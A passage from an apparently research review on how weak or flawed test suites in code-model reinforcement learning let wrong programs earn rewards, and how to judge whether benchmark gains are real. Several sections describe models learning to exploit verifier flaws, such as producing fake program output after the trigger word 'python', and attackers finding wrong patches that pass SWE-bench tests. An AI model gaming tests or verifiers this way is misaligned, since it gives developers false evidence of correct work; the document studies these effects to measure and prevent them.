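| Models | Not named | Nine, with 24 repairs each |
| Programs resubmitted | Solutions that passed LiveCodeBench's tests | Repairs that passed and differed from the original program |
| Number of programs | Not given | 216 |
| Rejected by LeetCode | 20% on medium problems, 40% on hard ones | 1.85% |

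*Precise Debugging Benchmark* explains its low rate by noting that a repair starts from a program that is correct except for a few inserted errors, so any code the model leaves alone stays correct. The rejected repairs did change more lines unnecessarily than the accepted ones, but four cases are too few to confirm the explanation.

The choice of inserted errors probably matters at least as much. The benchmark keeps an inserted error only if the existing tests catch it. If someone changes `<=` to `<` in a correct interval program, and no test's answer depends on how touching intervals are handled, the altered program passes and never enters the benchmark. The programs that models must repair therefore contain no inserted errors that LiveCodeBench's tests miss. A wrong repair can pass only if the model fixes an error incompletely or adds a new one.

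Chance can't explain the gap between the two checks, because four rejections among 216 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.7 to 4.7 percent, far below 20 percent. Newer models may explain part of the gap, but this is impossible to judge without knowing which models Ma and colleagues used.

The higher rates are more relevant to a coder that writes whole programs, but other estimates for such programs are lower. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a rate of 6.5 percent in a sample of 101, from a later version of the study by Ma and colleagues. The earlier version also found that replacing LiveCodeBench's tests with a stronger generated suite on 101 AtCoder problems lowered the average pass@1 by 9.56 percent of its original value. Generated suites may miss errors that LeetCode's tests catch, so these figures are probably underestimates. For *Rufus-Air*, the scores alone guaranteed a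 real gain only if fewer than about one in ten passing programs were wrong, and the estimates fall on both sides of that limit.

LiveCodeBench also rejects some correct programs. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of a method for coordinating language models on coding tasks, found four problems where the benchmark accepts only its stored answer, even though other answers are valid.

### Who chose the inputs and the answers

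The chance that two test suites share a blind spot depends partly on where their inputs and expected outputs came from. The table compares five benchmarks with KodCode, a synthetic training set from 2025. One model wrote both the solutions and the tests for KodCode, and the builders kept a problem if its solution passed its tests.

| Dataset | Who chose the inputs | Where the expected outputs came from | Use |
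|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | CURE and ZeroCoder score on it |
| MBPP+ | A model, then automatic small changes | A reference solution | Code-A1 scores on it |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest organisers and model-written generators | Contest organisers and reference solutions | CURE and ZeroCoder score on it |
| CodeContests | Contest organisers, then automatic small changes | Contest organisers, or agreement among 30 human solutions | CURE trains and scores on it |
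| SWE-bench | The project's developers | The same developers | A benchmark for coding agents |
| KodCode | A model | The same model, checked against its own solution | A training set for code models |

A reference solution removes only one way that two test suites can share a blind spot. LiveCodeBench's expected outputs are much more trustworthy than KodCode's because a model's misunderstanding of the task can't easily affect them. But models helped choose the inputs for both suites, so both may omit the same cases.

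KodCode's filter has the same weakness as the *Olmo 3* filter described earlier. If the model's solution and tests both keep touching intervals separate when they should be merged, the solution passes and the problem stays in the dataset with a wrong expected output.

MBPP+ consists of short exercises and CodeContests of contest problems, but both rely on small changes to existing inputs, so both probably lack very large inputs. SWE-bench's tests have the most distinctive source. Developers wrote them to protect their own fixes, often without considering other ways to resolve the issue, which helps explain why the tests can be both too weak and too strict.

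### CURE trains and scores on the same dataset

For CURE, Wang and colleagues took the easier problems from CodeContests and split them at random into 4,500 for training and 200 for one of the evaluation benchmarks. The tests that rewarded the coder therefore came from the same process as the tests that scored it on those 200 problems, although the problems were different.

Slow programs are the most plausible shared blind spot. If both sets of tests contain few large inputs, a brute-force program that tries every possibility can earn the full reward in training. The coder could then write more brute-force programs for the 200 evaluation problems and raise its score, even though a contest judge would reject them.

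The estimate that only 4 percent of passing programs give wrong answers may also be too low for CURE's data. Li and colleagues measured it on the validation part of CodeContests, after filtering the validation and test parts to remove problems with too few tests. Together those parts contain fewer than 300 problems, so most of CURE's 4,700 problems must have come from the training part, which wasn't filtered this way.

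The coder's score did not rise most on the 200 held-out problems, where the gain should have been largest if the coder had mainly learned to exploit blind spots specific to CodeContests.

| Benchmark | Gain of the 7-billion-parameter model, in points | Gain of the 14-billion-parameter model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 200 held-out problems | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 4.3 | 7.0 |
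| LiveBench | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| MBPP | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| CodeForces | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 4.3 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one, close to the gains on CodeContests. This is modest evidence against a large effect specific to CodeContests. It is little help in detecting blind spots the benchmarks share, and LiveCodeBench and CodeForces also consist of contest problems. MBPP's tests differ most in origin, and the larger model gained least there, but it had less room to improve because it already solved 76.3 percent of MBPP before training.

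A benchmark's blind spots can also distort measurements of how well a model writes tests. Wang and colleagues needed correct programs to check generated tests on LiveCodeBench and CodeForces, so they used solutions by another model, QwQ-32B, that had passed all of the benchmark's tests. If one of these solutions contained an error, a valid test that exposed it would count as wrong, as in CURE's training reward. The reported accuracy of the tests therefore measures how often they agree with programs that the benchmark accepts.

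### Why weak tests on both sides are not enough

The third premise is about the same errors that training rewards, so the share of errors that each suite accepts can't establish it. Suppose a coder makes five kinds of error equally often, and the training tests and two benchmarks, X and Y, each accept one of the five.

| Kind of error | Training tests | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
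| Keeps touching intervals separate | accept | accept | reject |
| Fails on an empty list | reject | reject | accept |
| Fails on unsorted intervals | reject | reject | reject |
| Drops repeated intervals | reject | reject | reject |
| Mishandles one interval inside another | reject | reject | reject |

All three suites accept 20 percent of the errors, but the same training can change their scores by different amounts. If training makes 10 percent of all programs keep touching intervals separate instead of crashing, the score on X rises by 10 points and the score on Y doesn't change.

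More generally, let *t<sub>k</sub>* be the fraction of programs with error *k* that the training tests accept, and *b<sub>k</sub>* the same fraction for the benchmark tests. The formula for two development methods from the N-version research applies here too. The average share of errors that both suites accept is

$$E[t\,b] = E[t]\,E[b] + \text{Cov}(t,b)$$

where the average runs over the coder's errors. With benchmark X, the overlap is 20 percent, and with Y it is zero. If the suites' verdicts were independent, it would be 4 percent. Audits of single suites estimate only the two averages. A common origin makes a positive covariance likely, but doesn't reveal its size.

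Even the covariance describes only the opportunity for a misleading gain. If training changes the share of programs with error *k* by Δ*s<sub>k</sub>*, and the tests stay the same, the hidden-error share changes by

$$\Delta H = \sum_k b_k \,\Delta s_k$$

so an error that both suites accept does no harm to the comparison unless it becomes more common on the benchmark problems. A direct study would have to sort the hidden errors on training and benchmark problems into kinds, check which suites accept each kind, and count them before and after training. No published study appears to have done this.

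### The nearest measurement

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. They audited SWE-Gym, a training set whose builders collected issues and tests the way SWE-bench's did and applied the same check to the developers' fix. Two models reviewed patches that had passed the tests. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models rated it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that worked in both the original code and the developers' version. By this rule, 26.1 percent of 1,854 passing patches were wrong. The models did not both rate another 37.3 percent as correct, so the true share may be higher.

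The result is similar to the 19.78 percent that *SWE-ABS* found on SWE-bench Verified, so this way of collecting tests seems to produce weak suites for both training and evaluation. But the two percentages don't show how many kinds of error the suites have in common, because the SWE-Gym audit counted only patches that broke existing behaviour, while *SWE-ABS* also counted patches that failed to do what the issue required. The SWE-Gym patches also came from a single 9-billion-parameter model, and the *SWE-ABS* patches came from 30 leading agents.

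Model-written tests for the same projects that SWE-bench uses can have gaps. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which trains a model to write tests for software issues, reports that some incomplete tests passed its reward check, including one for a Django task. As a result, the measured improvement in test writing was larger than the real one.

There is better evidence that training and benchmark tests share the opposite flaw, rejecting correct patches. In the SWE-Gym sample that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74 percent of the tasks that their model never solved had such a test, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed found flaws in 59.4 percent. In both datasets, tests require names or exact wording that the issue doesn't mention. One SWE-Gym task was to add a warning about an outdated feature, and the hidden test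 required the developers' exact sentence. All eight patches in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed, so GRPO rewarded the coder for guessing the wording.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, this habit gave models no advantage on benchmarks whose tests had the same flaw. They trained one set of models on 512 original tasks and another on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, then scored both on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The models trained on audited tasks scored higher, by 2.4 and 2.7 points. The benchmarks used different projects from the training set, and learning one project's wording may not help with another's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flaw, however, because the audited set also had more hard tasks on which the model could earn a reward.

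Zhang and colleagues added tests to 143 of the audited tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the false positives (wrong patches that pass) in a sample of patches from training. Models trained with the additional tests scored about the same on both benchmarks as models trained without them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the benchmarks' tests also accept wrong patches, so the scores couldn't have shown whether the models wrote fewer of them. Running the counterexample check on both groups' passing benchmark patches would show whether they did, and sorting the errors by kind would give a first estimate of how much the training and benchmark tests' blind spots overlap.

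## Training on weak tests and scoring on stronger ones

Stronger benchmark tests can reveal some errors that a shared blind spot hides. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained some models on weak tests and others on stronger tests, then scored both groups with the stronger ones.

### Two arms that differ only in their tests

The experiment used the short Python exercises from MBPP, which have about three original tests each, and the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per exercise. Programs earned a reward in the weak arm for passing the original tests, and in the strong arm for passing the extra tests, whether or not they passed the original ones. Both arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. Zhang then repeated the design with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

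The final scores came from 292 other problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and always used the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the decision rule before collecting the data. Under that rule, the weak arm had to end less than 1.5 points behind the strong arm, with 95 percent confidence.

The average training reward was about 58.8 percent in the weak arm and 50.4 percent in the strong arm, a difference of 8.37 points. On the held-out problems, the weak arm scored 0.20 points lower. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the permitted margin. So the weak tests inflated the training reward considerably, but the model learned about as much from them as from the strong tests.

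The bound looks less tight when compared with how much the models improved. Both arms gained only about 2 points on the held-out problems, so a gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. Zhang acknowledges that five seeds can't reliably detect a gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Zhang also doesn't report scores on the held-out problems using the original tests alone, which is how a benchmark with the same blind spots as the training tests would have scored them. For the DeepSeek and Llama models, Zhang did rescore the held-out programs by requiring them to pass both suites. This lowered every arm's score by nearly the same amount, between 0.2 and 0.9 points, but it shows the effect of adding tests rather than removing them.

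On the training exercises, about 58.8 percent of the weak arm's programs passed the original tests, and 50.0 percent passed both suites. The other 8.8 percent, the *disputed* programs, earned a reward but failed the extra tests. They made up roughly 15 percent of all rewarded programs. That share barely changed during training, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter to 15.2 percent in the last.

If that share also held on a benchmark with the original tests, the number of disputed programs would grow only in proportion to the score, and they would account for about 15 percent of any gain.

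### What the weak tests rewarded

Zhang classified all 2,821 disputed programs under written rules and found that only 47.57 percent were wrong. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 percent, because the errors cluster on a few exercises. The estimate started at 68.84 percent and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. By the final estimate, about 4.2 percent of all programs the weak arm generated in training were wrong but rewarded.

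One exercise asks for the longest run of uppercase letters in a string. The reference solution that supplied the expected outputs replaces its stored maximum each time instead of keeping the larger value. For the string "Aaa" it returns 0, although the right answer is 1. As a result, 48 of the 102 extra tests for this exercise require wrong answers. In other cases, the extra tests used inputs that the exercise ruled out, or rejected correct programs for being slow.

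The strong arm therefore also trained on a flawed reward, and both arms were then scored with the same kind of tests. A strong-arm model could have scored higher on the held-out problems by learning conventions peculiar to the extra tests, but that would have widened the gap, so it can't explain why the gap was small. Errors that both suites accept are a more serious limitation. Code with such errors would be rewarded during training in either arm and would then raise that arm's final score, so the experiment can detect only errors that the extra tests reject.

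Zhang could predict fairly well on which exercises the weak tests would reward disputed programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang recorded what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across exercises, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of disputed programs among those rewarded in training. Controlling for difficulty lowered the correlation only to 0.79. In the other two model families it was 0.81 and 0.70.

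The disputed programs were also concentrated in certain exercises. On the 77 exercises that this static audit flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the disputed programs. However, sixteen samples are too few to reveal every rare error, and programs written during training later exposed problems in 74 exercises that the audit had found clean.

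### Selecting existing errors or learning to exploit them

A weak suite can reward errors that the coder would have made anyway, which Zhang calls *selection*. In *learned exploitation*, the coder makes an error more often because that error has earned a reward. GRPO had opportunities to cause learned exploitation. In 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every passing program was disputed, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to disputed programs.

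Zhang found several signs of selection. The share of disputed programs was already at its long-run level in the first steps. The 55 wrong programs on the exercise with the most persistent errors were all different, so the coder had not converged on one trick. Zhang also sampled new programs from the three untrained models for 11 exercises with persistent errors, keeping those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11, the untrained models' programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.

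That last result shows where the errors came from, but it is weak evidence against drift. GRPO can only reinforce programs that the coder already samples, so an error that training amplifies will normally exist before training. The finding that these errors did not become more common matters more for interpreting a benchmark gain.

Zhang ran a further test of whether the share of groups where every passing program was disputed grows during training. In new runs, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm and a preregistered definition of growth. Neither model met that definition. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the analysis had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, the analysis would have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run 63 percent of the time.

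In the Llama runs, hidden errors may also have grown in proportion to the score. By one estimate, the share of disputed programs rose by 0.155 percentage points per 100 steps, though another estimate was not clearly different from zero. The share of programs that passed both suites rose by 1.26 points per 100 steps. Over 800 steps, these rates would add about 1.2 points of disputed programs and 10 points of programs that passed both suites. A benchmark using the original tests would have overstated the improvement, but most of the gain it measured would have been real.

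These results are evidence against large drift in small models on short exercises. If the weak arm had been replacing failures mainly with disputed programs, the disputed share of rewarded programs would have risen, and the arm would probably have fallen behind on the held-out problems. The experiment is weaker evidence about errors that need longer training to develop. The reported counts imply that each 400-step run produced 6,400 programs, or 800 groups of eight, so each of the 250 exercises came up only about three times, and about six times in the longer runs. An error rewarded on only one exercise therefore had few chances to spread. To become more common, an error would have to come from a habit that is rewarded on many exercises.

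The only hint of damage came from the Qwen model, whose weak arm finished 1.60 points behind the strong arm on the 47 held-out MBPP exercises that the static audit flagged, and level with it on the other 81. But Zhang ran this analysis after seeing the data, five exercises accounted for 60 percent of the gap, and the DeepSeek result went in the opposite direction. The experiment also can't show what happens when a tester trains alongside the coder, because people wrote the original tests and the tests stayed fixed during training.

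### Weak tests with larger models and harder problems

Other results suggest that weak tests can do more harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on 8,520 contest problems with tests chosen to cover difficult cases. In a separate trial, they mixed in unfiltered problems from other sources, and accuracy on the test set suddenly dropped midway through training. They had also examined the training set of DeepCoder, another code model, and found wrong programs that passed all of its tests but failed the contest's official ones.

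Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to write brute-force programs that were too slow. Training could plausibly spread brute force across many problems, because a brute-force program can earn a reward on any problem whose tests use only small inputs. A mistake about one MBPP exercise can't spread to other problems like this. This difference might explain the contrast with Zhang's result better than model size does.

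The trial can't confirm that explanation, because the added problems changed the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the tests, and some may have had wrong expected outputs. Chen and colleagues show the drop as a curve and don't report how many accepted programs were wrong. Zhang's comparison isolates the effect of the tests much better, since only the tests differed. Still, the AceReason-Nemotron trial shows what drift could look like on a benchmark that rejects the new errors. If the benchmark had accepted them, the score might have stayed level or risen.

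To improve the tests for contest problems, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, had a model write programs that generate ordinary and extreme inputs. They kept an input only if two trusted solutions returned the same answer within the time and memory limits. When an input failed, the model received the error message and revised its generator, up to three times. The final dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

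Fu and colleagues report that training on this dataset improved performance, especially on medium and hard problems, and made training more stable. This fits the idea that stronger tests matter more when problems have many unusual cases. But the procedure improves the expected outputs as well as the choice of inputs, and it adds checking programs for problems with several valid answers. The benefit may therefore come partly from rejecting fewer correct programs, not only from accepting fewer wrong ones.

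### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the effect of verifier errors depended heavily on the kind of error. Each problem was a sum of several decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew the right answer. They deliberately made the verifier accept certain wrong answers, such as any that contained a chosen word. The table shows how often the trained models answered new problems correctly on one attempt.

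| What the verifier wrongly accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Wrong answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than accepting every answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their answers and mostly still calculated correctly, but training did little to improve them further because every such answer earned a reward. When the word was "python", the models began to write text that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, and the reward reinforced this even though the result was usually wrong.

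Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*. They compute the advantage *A*\* that each output would earn from a perfect verifier, then average it over the set *S<sub>t</sub>* of outputs containing the trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. Egashira and colleagues trained models with many three-word triggers and found that the outcome depended both on this value and on how common the trigger was before training. Four examples from OLMo3-7B show the pattern.

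| Phrase that earned a reward | Outputs with it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The common phrase with a negative value made the model collapse into repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rarer phrase with a negative value did no lasting harm, because correct answers, most of which lacked it, became more common. Both phrases with positive values spread and limited the model's improvement.

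The same calculation helps explain why ordinary gaps in a test suite may do limited damage. In the earlier group of eight interval programs, a suite without the touching pair rewards three correct programs and two strict ones. A perfect verifier would give these five programs an average advantage of +0.46. The programs that a weak suite rewards are still better than average because a wrong program usually has to handle ordinary inputs to pass. Training could then stall before the coder learns the unusual case, but a complete collapse would be less likely. A wrong expected output for the touching pair is again more dangerous because it rewards only the two strict programs, whose conditional advantage is −0.77.

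A verifier's overall error rate doesn't show such differences. Egashira and colleagues compared a rule that accepted approximate answers on both sides of the right one with a rule that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse results, apparently because it trained the model to overestimate or underestimate.

How consistently an error earns a reward also matters. When answers containing "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. Tests that catch an error on only some training problems might therefore stop it from spreading to others. The benefit was smaller for less harmful triggers, such as "Certainly". An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained as if the verifier had no flaw.

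Occasionally using a perfect verifier also helped. Using it every ten steps largely prevented the stalled progress, but preventing collapse with "python" required using it every two steps. In most cases the trigger still spread, and the model learned to combine it with correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies reaches a similar conclusion about verifiers in general. They call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable errors can make learning stall or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. Gupta and Joshi put Zhang's result in this last group.

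This distinction explains the opposite outcomes well, but it relies partly on hindsight. The evidence that Zhang's errors were not exploitable is that they didn't grow during training. Some of the same errors might spread on other problems or in longer runs. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the labels a model predicted. Models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and reward and true performance diverged from about step 250. A 150-step run like those used for CURE's frozen tester and ZeroCoder could have ended before such a divergence appeared.

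The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Egashira and colleagues designed their errors to be easy to trigger, and the same trigger worked on all 32,000 training problems. In Zhang's experiment, most errors depended on one exercise that came up a few times. Errors in real training tests probably lie between these two cases. A habit such as brute force is closer to the arithmetic triggers than a mistake about uppercase letters is.

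### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve on a benchmark even when its reward contains no information about correctness. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the gain disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

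*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little or even a harmful effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained only slightly. The official chat format made the base model perform much worse, so its starting score was probably too low, and some of the apparent improvement may have come from adapting to the format. Another explanation is that the model had memorised test problems. On a benchmark without such problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

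Another proposed explanation is that the training method, GRPO, has a clipping rule that favours answers the model already tends to give. For this Qwen model, those include code-like reasoning that works well on mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. Its experiments used data that the researchers believe was not in the model's training set, and Gupta and Joshi report gains in models outside the Qwen family as well.

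*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a broader account, in which the result depends on the starting model and the information in the prompt. When the researchers trained two versions of a model on identical outputs with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. They also trained an OLMo-2 model on meaningless sequences of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the sequences came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. On this view, random rewards can make it easier for a model to use an ability it already has. This is compatible with memorisation, since a model can already produce a solution it remembers.

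These gains are a different problem from hidden errors. The mathematics benchmark checks final answers, so the model did give more correct ones, but the gain doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. To find out whether it did, developers need a control run with random rewards and otherwise identical training.

Zhang's experiment had no run with random rewards. Both arms gained about 2 points, and if random rewards had produced the same gain, the near tie would be little evidence about whether training on weak tests works as well as training on strong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe code experiments that make this less likely, because models learned nothing when random errors made the test verdicts uninformative. But those experiments were separate from Zhang's, and the mathematics results show how much the effect of random rewards can vary between models.

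## What makes an evaluation independent of the training tests

Zhang's comparison could detect harm from weak training tests only where the stronger tests rejected errors that the weak ones accepted. The same limit applies to any evaluation of a trained coder. For judging a benchmark gain, an evaluation counts as *independent* of the training tests if it rejects a known and sufficient share of the wrong programs that those tests accept. That share is

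$$d = \Pr(\text{evaluation rejects} \mid \text{program is wrong, training tests accept})$$

Training and evaluation problems usually differ, so measuring *d* means writing tests for the evaluation problems by the same method that produced the training tests.

A suite's overall detection rate is a weak indicator of *d*, because two suites that each miss 20 percent of errors may miss the same errors or entirely different ones. A suite that rejected only the errors the training tests accept would have a poor overall detection rate but would be ideal for finding drift.

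How large *d* must be depends on the gain in question. In run B of the earlier accounting, the audit suite rejected 16 points' worth of passing programs. Since it caught 80 percent of hidden errors, those errors totaled 20 points. If developers knew only that it caught at least half, the total could be as high as 32 points. With a *d* of 5 percent, the 10 points of errors that training added would lower the audit gain by only half a point, which sampling error could easily hide.

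An evaluation must also accept correct programs, since a suite that rejects everything has a perfect *d*. Ray gives an example from outside code, in which the jsonschema library rejected all 80 faulty tool calls only because it couldn't parse them. Those rejections don't show how well the library checks calls it can parse.

### Three sources of dependence

Two test suites can depend on each other through their inputs, their expected outputs, or the errors their builders had in mind. The first two correspond to flaws described earlier, where no test includes an isolated touching pair or a test expects the wrong answer for one. The third is easier to overlook. A builder who worries about empty and unsorted lists might write a hundred tests, all with correct answers from a trusted reference solution, and never think of intervals that touch.

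In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this risk by having one agent repair the code and another write the test. The test-writing agent doesn't see the fix, and the repair agent can't change the test. In one Django task, the first fix checked an argument's type only if the argument was non-empty, and the separately written test exposed the mistake. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both agents can still misread the issue in the same way.

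### Another model, or more of the same tests

A tester from another company is not necessarily independent, since most of the overlap in models' failures remained when earlier experiments paired different models. Results from Tao and colleagues suggest that test quality matters more than who made the tester. On SWE-bench Verified, their untrained repair agent, a Qwen model, resolved 61.2 percent of tasks without tests. Tests written by the same Qwen model lowered this to 57.3 percent, while tests from GPT-5.6-sol raised it to 65.3 percent.

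GPT-5.6-sol comes from another company, but it also writes better tests. After training, 62.2 percent of the Qwen tester's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code, up from 22.2 percent. With these tests, a trained repair agent's score rose from 68.3 to 72.6 percent. That gain was about as large as the gain from GPT-5.6-sol's tests, even though the Qwen tester and the repair agent started from the same model. The comparison is rough because the two gains were measured on different repair agents.

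This training also tied the tester to the official tests, because the tester earned the full reward only if its tests accepted and rejected the same patches as the official tests, out of up to eight samples. It would have earned less for a test that exposed a wrong patch the official tests had accepted. Such a tester can be very useful for repairing code but a poor choice for finding that benchmark's blind spots.

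A larger suite built by the same method may or may not be independent. Fifty random two-interval lists almost never catch the strict comparison error. A thousand catch it about 12 percent of the time, and ten thousand about 74 percent. By the definition above, the largest suite is fairly independent of the smallest one for this error. But if the generator always leaves a gap between intervals, no number of tests will catch the error.

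### Human tests with gaps of their own

A person can omit the touching pair from a test suite just as a model can. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence about such gaps. The paper's system has a model write security tests for coding tasks built from real vulnerabilities. The researchers compared these tests with the project maintainers' own, using 2,450 solutions from two coding agents across 347 tasks. All the solutions had passed the functional tests.

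The two suites disagreed on 179 solutions. To determine which suite was wrong in each case, the researchers used a language model to attack each solution in its own environment. They checked 33 of the results by hand and overturned two. They use "false positive" for a secure solution that a suite rejects, which is a false negative in this report.

| Wrong verdict | Maintainers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
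|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vulnerable solution (out of 1,815) | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |
| Rejected a secure solution (out of 635) | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |

AuraForge's tests wrongly accepted 25 vulnerable solutions and wrongly rejected 18 secure ones, but there were almost three times as many vulnerable solutions as secure ones. The rate of wrong rejections was therefore twice the rate of wrong acceptances. For the maintainers' tests, it was ten times the rate of wrong acceptances. The two suites wrongly accepted vulnerable solutions at rates too similar to tell apart.

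Of the 106 wrong rejections by the maintainers' tests, 68 occurred because a test required some detail of the original fix. One task involved markdownify, which converts web pages to plain formatted text. A heading tag with a huge number in its name could make the program use gigabytes of memory. The maintainers' fix treated every such tag as a level-six heading, and their test required that result. Four solutions printed the heading as ordinary text instead, which was just as safe, but the test rejected them.

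Of the 30 vulnerable solutions that the maintainers' tests accepted, 23 passed because the tests covered only one input or one path through the code. For example, Sentry, an error-monitoring service, lets users link a company login to an existing account. The maintainers' test checked that a logged-out attacker couldn't link their login to someone else's account. Four solutions blocked that attacker but let any logged-in user take over another person's account. AuraForge's tests also included a logged-in attacker and rejected all four.

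AuraForge's own misses had a different main cause. In 14 of 25 cases, the test could not have detected the vulnerability, often because it replaced the vulnerable step with a fake. Nine of those 14 cases came from one project. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these failures in both suites to tests written around a particular implementation.

AuraForge's tests rejected all 30 vulnerable solutions that the maintainers' tests accepted, but this doesn't show that the two suites are independent, because the researchers counted a solution as secure whenever both suites accepted it. A vulnerability that both suites missed could therefore never appear in the data. If the misses were statistically independent, we would expect about 0.4 shared misses (30 × 25/1,760, where 1,760 is the number of solutions that both suites rejected). The actual number could be much higher, because both suites started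 from the same known vulnerabilities.

511 solutions passed both suites. If only 30 of those were vulnerable, the maintainers' tests would have missed 60 vulnerable solutions and AuraForge's tests would have caught half of them. The study is good evidence that human tests can be inaccurate, but we can't use it to calculate *d*.

### Judges, known mistakes and deliberate attacks

Contest organisers or site staff maintain the tests used by official online judges, such as LeetCode's, and usually keep them private. These tests can catch slow programs and failures on rare cases, as the resubmitted LiveCodeBench solutions showed. Privacy also keeps the tests out of training data. In December 2024, AtCoder stopped publishing the tests for new contests, according to Ma and colleagues. But developers who can't see the tests can't easily work out which errors the judge misses. A judge also covers only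 its own site's problems, and if the training tests came from the same site, the two sets of tests may share inputs.

Developers can measure what a test suite catches by running it on real wrong submissions. Ma and colleagues collected about 67,000 wrong human submissions to 1,840 contest problems. A developer could run the training tests on these, keep the submissions that pass, and count how many the evaluation rejects. Even if only a tenth passed, that would leave about 6,700 wrong programs for estimating *d*.

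This estimate would hold for the errors that people make and a contest judge notices. Errors that the judge misses are not in the collection, and a trained coding model may make different mistakes from people. A high average detection rate can also hide gaps. The best suites that Ma and colleagues built caught about nine in ten wrong submissions, but they caught every known wrong submission for only 32.6 percent of the problems. Such suites are easy to build when many people have already attempted a problem, but they can't be built without any earlier attempts.

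Adversarial strengthening, which adds tests designed to catch deliberately wrong patches, doesn't need past submissions. Yu and colleagues used it to strengthen the tests for 50.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. UTBoost, an earlier method that simply had a model write more tests, strengthened 2 percent. Targeting specific wrong patches seems to work much better than asking for more tests, although the newer method also targeted lines that the old tests never ran.

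The builder's idea of likely errors matters a great deal here because a model invents the incorrect patches. Three language models vote on whether each altered patch is still correct. If they vote yes but a test rejects the patch, the system treats the test as too strict and loosens it. If all three models classified touching intervals as separate, the system could therefore remove the test that catches the strict program. Running the developers' fix on every new test guards against some of these mistakes. The method uses model calls rather than expert time, but it needs a trusted fix to start from.

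Attacks can also show how often a test suite can be made to accept wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker who could revise failed attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. The figure was at least 25 percent for R2E-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. These similar rates don't establish that the benchmark and the training set accept the same errors, or that a coder would make those errors without trying to cheat.

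### Reference programs and properties

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If one program is a trusted reference, nobody has to write the expected outputs by hand. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. Hidden tests compare the new version's results with those of NetworkX on directed and undirected graphs, empty graphs and several other kinds of input.

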